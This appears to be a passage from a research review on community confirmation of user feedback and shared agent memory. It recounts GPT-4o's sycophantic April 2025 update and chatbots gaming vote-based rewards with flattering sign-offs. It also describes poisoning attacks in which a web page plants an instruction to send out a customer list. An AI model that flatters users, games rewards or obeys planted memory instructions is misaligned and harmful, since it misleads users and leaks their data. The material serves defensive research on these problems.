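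These results don't transfer directly to users' votes, because the method needs several people to judge the same pair, which thumbs-up buttons don't provide, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for hostile raters in training based on comparisons between sequences of actions. The method learns a trust value for each rater along with the reward. Careless raters get values near zero, while raters who are consistently wrong get negative values, so the program reverses their choices. The method assumes that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. It also has to learn who is reliable from the ratings themselves, which is a problem when most honest people approve of the wrong thing.

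### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and had noticed a problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

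OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and neither account gives the weight of the votes or measures their effect separately, so the votes may have been only part of the cause.

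Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no test for it. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

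The users in that trial had much the same role as Liu and Mazumder's confirmers. They were ordinary people who tried the change before everyone else got it, and their approval helped to get it admitted. Nothing suggests that any of them were hostile or careless. They were answering whether they liked the model, and they said they did.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users reacted well to it. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Most of these changes add a different kind of judgment, and only the early trials would gather opinions from more users.

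### Why more approval does not help

A larger K can make this problem worse. Suppose 70% of users would approve a flattering answer and 50% would approve a franker, more useful one. If an answer needs three approvals in a row, the flattering one passes 34.3% of the time and the frank one 12.5%. The flattering answer is then about 2.7 times as likely to pass, up from 1.4 times with a single approval. With K at 10, it is about 29 times as likely. This happens even if users know what they like and vote independently. Choosing the confirmers at random would not help, because the population as a whole favors the flattering answer.

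Weighting raters by reliability could have a similar effect. If most raters reward flattery, a method that infers the right answers from everyone's choices will tend to count flattery as right. The few who consistently rate it poorly will look unreliable, and a method that reverses hostile votes could count their objections as approval.

Nie and colleagues at Meta found several ways in which users' approval differs from quality. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give it to the final answer. A model trained to predict their votes therefore preferred long answers over clarifying questions. People also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. The researchers decided to use predicted votes only as one of the scores for ranking possible training answers, not as a direct reward.

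Han and colleagues did use predicted hearts as a direct reward and ran into the same difficulty. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the reward model's training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias. Helpfulness and safety scores still fell as the chatbot was trained to win more hearts.

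The harm may be greater when people ask for personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might be weakening people's judgment, for instance by confirming false beliefs or telling them what to do about a relationship. Conversations with these signs received a larger share of thumbs-up votes than the baseline. People like being told they are right even when they are wrong, and they usually vote before they see any consequences.

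OpenAI's proposal to wait for a longer-term measure is sensible, but its usefulness depends on the measure, and return visits would be a poor one. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If the answers that earn hearts also bring people back, a developer who rewards return visits may get much the same flattery.

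A developer could instead ask people about an answer some time after they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the chatbot had written or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many of them regretted it almost at once. A later question would catch these regrets. It would help less with another group of about 50, who had acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed. Most of them still believed what it had told them, so they would probably still have given the answer a thumbs-up. Severe cases like these were very rare.

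## PerMIT: shared agent memory confirmed by a community

A vote used in training changes a model's weights, and its effect is hard to undo. AI agents can also learn without training, by saving notes and reading them later. If many agents share one memory, each can use what the others have learned. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to guard a shared memory. The method changes no model weights, so the system can delete a bad entry.

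The researchers, from Stony Brook University and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, drew on computer security and did not cite Liu and Mazumder, but arrived at much the same rule. A new entry becomes available to everyone only after enough different users have approved it. PerMIT is the most developed version of the idea so far, with rules for disputes, a mathematical limit on how often bad entries get through, and tests. It differs from the original proposal in that the entries are notes for software agents, the confirmers may be language models, and the system asks whoever wants to use an entry to confirm it instead of choosing confirmers at random.

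### How poison gets into a shared memory

An attacker can get agents to write his entries for him, so he doesn't need access to the memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent summarises the page in its own words and saves the summary, which now looks like one of its own harmless notes. Weeks later a user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list. In a shared memory, the victim may be someone whose agent never saw the page. An attacker who is also a user can plant an entry just by talking to the agent. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on a memory with no defence, and the attack succeeded 65.3% of the time.

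### Approving exact words for one tool

PerMIT divides an agent's work between two language models. One plans and uses tools, such as a program that sends email, but cannot read outside content until someone has approved it. The other can read web pages and unapproved notes but has no tools. When the reading model finds something useful, the planning model receives only a handle, a label that stands for the text without revealing it.

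Suppose a user asks her agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister. The planning model puts a handle in the body of the email. Before the email goes out, the software stops at a confirmation gate and shows her the exact text behind the handle, its source and her original request. She approves the text if it is the phone number and rejects it if it is a planted instruction to forward her files. A language model can also decide for her.

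Each approval covers one exact text and one tool. Once a user has approved emailing a number, the agent can email it again without asking, but it needs a new approval to use the number with a different sensitive tool. Jiang and colleagues proved that an agent under these rules can pass a text to a sensitive tool only if its user typed the text or approved it for that tool, and they checked the proof by computer. The proof doesn't make combinations safe, because a user may approve a recipient and a message separately without having agreed to send that message to that recipient.

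The researchers tested the gate on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant an instruction in an email and trigger it in a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model decided what the gate accepted. But even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% succeeded, depending on the agent's model. Most of the protection in this test came from keeping text away from the planning model, so the test is weak evidence of how well the gatekeepers judged. The gatekeepers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless texts on the four main models.

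### From one approval to ten

A user who has approved a text can publish it to the shared memory as a candidate, like a taught example in the unverified buffer. Other users' agents can find the candidate, but each agent's user or gatekeeper must approve it before the agent can use it. Each approval also counts as an endorsement of that exact text for that tool. After N endorsements, the system promotes the candidate, which is PerMIT's equivalent of admission. Other agents can then use it with the same tool without asking for approval. N corresponds to K, and the researchers set it to 10 in their main tests.

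PerMIT specifies several details that Liu and Mazumder left open. The publisher's decision to share an entry does not count towards N. Each account can endorse an entry only once, for one tool, and closing the window without answering does not count. If someone who has already judged an entry sees it again, a second approval adds nothing, but a rejection still counts. The system promotes an entry only at the end of a fixed period, which leaves time for objections. In the tested version, the endorsements also had to come from at least two separate groups of users, with at most five counted from each.

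Anyone can approve a candidate for their own agent, so it is useful before the community confirms it. This is like letting Priya's phrase work on her own account before everyone else gets it. Personal approval also gives people a reason to check entries, since they need the answers for their own tasks.

Tying endorsements to exact words avoids guessing whether two wordings mean the same thing, but every new wording needs ten endorsements of its own. An attacker can also reword a rejected entry and show it to the same people, and any who approved the first version can endorse the new one. PerMIT slows this down by limiting how many entries each account can submit in a given period.

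### When someone rejects an entry

PerMIT treats a rejection as the start of a dispute. The entry stops moving towards promotion for every tool and carries a visible warning, though people can still approve it for their own use. If a single "no" could reject an entry outright, most good entries would be kept out with N at 10, as the earlier calculations showed.

A panel of later users then settles the dispute. Their votes are the decisions they make at their own gates when they want to use the entry, so nobody has to convene the panel. Only people who have not judged the entry before can vote, and the panel has at most 31 votes. Twenty approvals clear the entry, and 12 rejections remove it from the shared memory. A full panel always reaches a decision, because fewer than 20 approvals out of 31 votes means at least 12 rejections. A cleared entry still needs N endorsements for a tool, but the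 panel's approvals count towards them.

The bar of 20 is a compromise. The next table assumes that honest panel members reject poisoned entries 60% of the time and approve good entries 90% of the time, and that the attacker has one vote. The table's percentages are upper limits for entries that reach a panel.

| Approvals needed to clear | Rejections needed to evict | Poisoned entries cleared | Good entries evicted |
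|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 17.5% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.83% | 0.009% |
| 24 | 8 | 0.005% | 2.6% |

A threshold of 20 keeps both error rates below the researchers' target of 1%, whereas a simple majority would approve too many poisoned entries and a threshold of 24 would evict too many good ones. But the rate for good entries assumes that panel members are as tolerant as in the table. If they rejected 32% of good entries, as the wariest gatekeeper did on the four main models in the Trojan Hippo tests, a panel could evict up to 35% of the good entries it considered. Reviewing shared entries is a different task, so panel members may not be this strict, but the risk is a reason to measure how often they reject good entries before setting the threshold.

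PerMIT also guards against false flags. If panels keep overturning a user's objections, that user temporarily loses the right to start disputes, though the first overturned objection in each period carries no penalty. During the suspension, the user's approvals also stop counting towards promotion. Otherwise, an attacker could direct entries to users who could approve them but not object.

Users can also object after an entry is promoted. The system then suspends the entry, so that agents have to ask again before using it, and a new panel decides. If the panel evicts the entry, the system also quarantines any shared entries that agents derived from it. Liu and Mazumder wanted this kind of clean-up but offered no method for it. The system notifies people who approved the entry for themselves, but they keep their private copies, so poison can remain in those copies after it is removed from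 the shared memory.

PerMIT needs many answers, so it is better suited to large communities in which many people need the same information. The quiet service described earlier, with one answer every 40 days, would need about 400 days to collect ten endorsements and at least another 800 to clear a disputed entry.

### The chance of promoting poison

A poisoned entry can win promotion in two ways. Either it collects enough endorsements before anybody objects, or somebody objects and a panel wrongly clears it. Jiang and colleagues proved that the chance of success in any one attempt is no higher than the sum of two terms:

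(1 − q)<sup>N − f</sup> + P(at least m − s of k − s honest panel members approve)

Here q is the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison, f is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the number of those accounts that can vote on panels. The panel has k votes, and an entry needs m approvals to clear. In the main setting, q is 0.6, N is 10, f is 2, s is 1, k is 31 and m is 20.

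The first term covers promotion without an objection. The attacker's two accounts supply two of the ten endorsements, so eight honest reviewers must all miss the poison. The chance of that is 0.4<sup>8</sup>, or 0.066%. The second term covers a wrong decision by the panel. The attacker supplies one approval, so at least 19 of the other 30 members must approve, and each has a 40% chance of doing so. The chance that at least 19 approve is 0.83%, which brings the total to 0.896% per attempt.

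By comparison, asking three of these reviewers and rejecting the entry if any of them says "no" would admit 6.4% of poisoned entries. Each reviewer catches only 60% of poisoned entries, whereas those in the earlier calculations caught 85.5% of wrong examples. The 60% rate also has to hold for even the most easily fooled honest users the attacker can reach, because the formula assumes he can choose who sees the entry.

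Putting other values into the formula shows how much the result depends on the reviewers:

| Chance that a reviewer catches the poison | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 7.2% | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Doubling N from 10 to 20 barely changes the bound, because N does not affect the panel's decision. An entry that the panel clears must still collect N endorsements, but the formula leaves out this requirement, so raising N cannot shrink the second term. However, if reviewers catch 70% of poison instead of 60%, the bound at N = 10 falls by a factor of about 39. Once N is high enough, a developer would do better to give reviewers clearer information or recruit more careful ones than to require more endorsements.

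The bound also depends on how many accounts the attacker has. If he has five, and all of them can vote on panels, the bound rises from 0.9% to 6.2%. With ten, he can supply every endorsement himself, and the formula offers no protection. PerMIT counts every account he ever controls, including any he later abandons. A company might be able to limit this number among its employees, but a free public service usually could not, because one person can open many accounts (known as Sybil accounts). Choosing confirmers at random would help, but PerMIT does not do this.

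If every attempt had a 0.9% chance of success, an attacker who submitted 77 rewordings of the same false entry would have an even chance of getting at least one promoted. The limit on submissions therefore matters as much as the limit on each attempt's chance of success.

### Poison that fools most reviewers

The formula requires each honest reviewer to have at least a 60% chance of catching a particular poisoned entry, whatever earlier reviewers decided. Reviewers' mistakes need not be independent, but a convincing entry can push that chance below 60% by fooling most people in the same way.

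Suppose each reviewer has only a 30% chance of catching such an entry. The chance that all eight miss it is 5.8%, but if someone objects, a panel may still clear it 84% of the time. The bound on the chance that the entry is accepted is then about 90%, which is hardly any protection. The panel can overrule mistaken objections to good entries, but it can also overrule correct objections to bad entries that most people believe.

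An average catch rate can hide this problem. If reviewers catch half of all poisoned entries 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is still 60%, but the average bound is about 45% instead of 0.9%. The phrase "It's too bright in here" caused the same problem under the simple K-user rule. An attacker would focus on entries that people find hard to judge.

Jiang and colleagues found that correlated mistakes cause more poisoned entries to be promoted and more good entries to be evicted. They recommend choosing reviewers from different groups of users and different language models. This can help if the groups have different blind spots, but it cannot catch an entry that fools everyone. They acknowledge that no system based on human judgment can guarantee more.

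### Simulated attackers and reviewers

The researchers simulated five billion attempts to promote poison, using nine strategies such as resubmitting an entry after a setback and objecting to one's own entry in the hope of a favourable panel. No strategy exceeded the bound. An attacker who adapted to people's reactions showed his entry to far fewer people than one with a fixed audience of 12, but succeeded 42.8 times as often. Without the dispute procedure, promotion became almost certain as more people saw the poison, just as it did under the simple rule when a "no" had no effect.

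These results are a good check on the mathematics and the protocol's rules. They don't measure how often real people or language models catch poison, because the researchers set the reviewers' accuracy themselves.

A second simulation, with 120 users and 122 entries, two of them poisoned, measured how much work sharing saves. On average, each user gave about 3.9 approvals, compared with 6.2 when checking everything alone, a saving of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. These figures count only the approvals users had to give, not rejections or reading time.

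Raising N from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and reduced the bound on promoting poison by a factor of 58. That factor matches the result for reviewers who catch 40% of poison before a dispute and 60% on a panel, for whom the bound falls from about 61% to 1%. Most of the benefit came from raising N from a dangerously low value, and raising it further could not have reduced the bound below the panel's 0.83%.

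### Communities of up to 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues also let agents build a shared memory without human help. They gave communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents telephone-support tasks from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service problems. The agents worked on the tasks, wrote down what they had learned, checked it for safety and private details, and reviewed one another's entries.

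To test the defence, the researchers submitted 12 entries containing malicious instructions, and none was promoted. This is encouraging, but 12 entries are too few to establish that the promotion rate is low. If the true rate were 22%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no promotions in 12 tries. The researchers did not adapt the entries to fool these particular reviewers, and the result does not show whether individual agents approved any of them for their own use.

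They then gave the memories from the 90-agent communities to new agents and tested them on 24 other telephone-support tasks, twice each. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. "Promoted entries" are only those the community had confirmed, while "all shared entries" also includes unconfirmed ones.

| Model | No shared memory | Handwritten manual | Promoted entries | All shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
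| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0.882 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.885 | 0.896 |
| GLM-5 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Across all four community sizes, promoted entries raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.112 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5, which was already close to perfect, gained only 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance. The same experiment on banking tasks produced no detectable gain for any model. The researchers suggest that banking agents could already look up what they needed, while telephone support depended on experience nobody had written down. Teaching by users should likewise be most valuable for things no manual contains, such as local slang.

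All three models did even better with every shared entry than with only the promoted ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48 of 71 entries had been promoted, and the others evidently contained useful information. Withholding unconfirmed entries therefore reduced performance, but this comparison did not test the benefit of confirmation, which is resistance to attacks.

Each agent's reviewing workload did not increase much as the communities grew. Between 24 and 90 agents, the memory built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 7 entries to 48, while reviews per agent rose only from 13.9 to 14.3. With the other two models, reviews per agent fell. In the smallest communities, disputed entries stayed frozen because 12 agents could not supply the 20 approvals needed to clear one.

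Every agent in a community used the same model, so the reviewers probably shared many blind spots, and the bound is least reassuring when they do. The researchers also built only one memory for each model and community size, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between communities.

A promoted entry can also be false, since promotion shows only that the entry came through the gate and that enough reviewers approved it. If an agent misdiagnoses a fault and ten copies of the same model rate its explanation as plausible, the mistake can become shared knowledge even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a memory may contain inaccurate or invented information, and suggest adding quality checks.

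### Defences that do not count approvals

Sharma's defence, SMSR, uses cryptographic signatures rather than user confirmation. It signs each entry that an agent saves through the proper channel and ignores entries without a signature. This stops someone who breaks into the database from adding entries, but it doesn't stop a legitimate user from persuading the agent to save a false one.

To limit the harm from signed entries, SMSR finds the 20 entries most relevant to a question, draws five of them at random, and has the agent answer using only those five. It repeats the draw until it has five answers. A second language model judges whether each answer is correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR uses the most common verdict. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%, which is the upper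 limit on the attack's success rate. Sharma measured a rate of 8.0%. The attack made through queries alone had succeeded 65.3% of the time, and the defence reduced that to 5.3%.

This works from the first day and needs no community, but it requires five answers to every question. It weakens quickly if an attacker plants several entries. By the same calculation, the limit rises to 40% with two poisoned entries among the 20 and 68% with three. It would also handle new phrases poorly. If the memory held only one correct lesson about "kill the light", most draws would leave it out, just as they leave out a single poisoned entry.

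Louck's defence, TMA-NM, records where each entry came from and limits what the entry may do accordingly. Text from a web page cannot by itself trigger a payment or send out data, and neither can an agent's summary of that text, however harmless it looks. An action based on such text can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, support the details, or if the user authorises that particular action. Unlike an approval in PerMIT, which lasts, this authorisation works only once.

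Across eight language models, undefended agents carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised where the text came from. With TMA-NM, they carried out none and still completed every legitimate action that trusted sources supported. Repeating a false claim in many untrusted entries does not help the attacker, because repetition does not make them trusted. But Louck does not try to stop poisoned entries from biasing an agent's answers, and does not cover memory shared between agents. The method also needs trusted sources that contain the answer, which do not exist for household slang.
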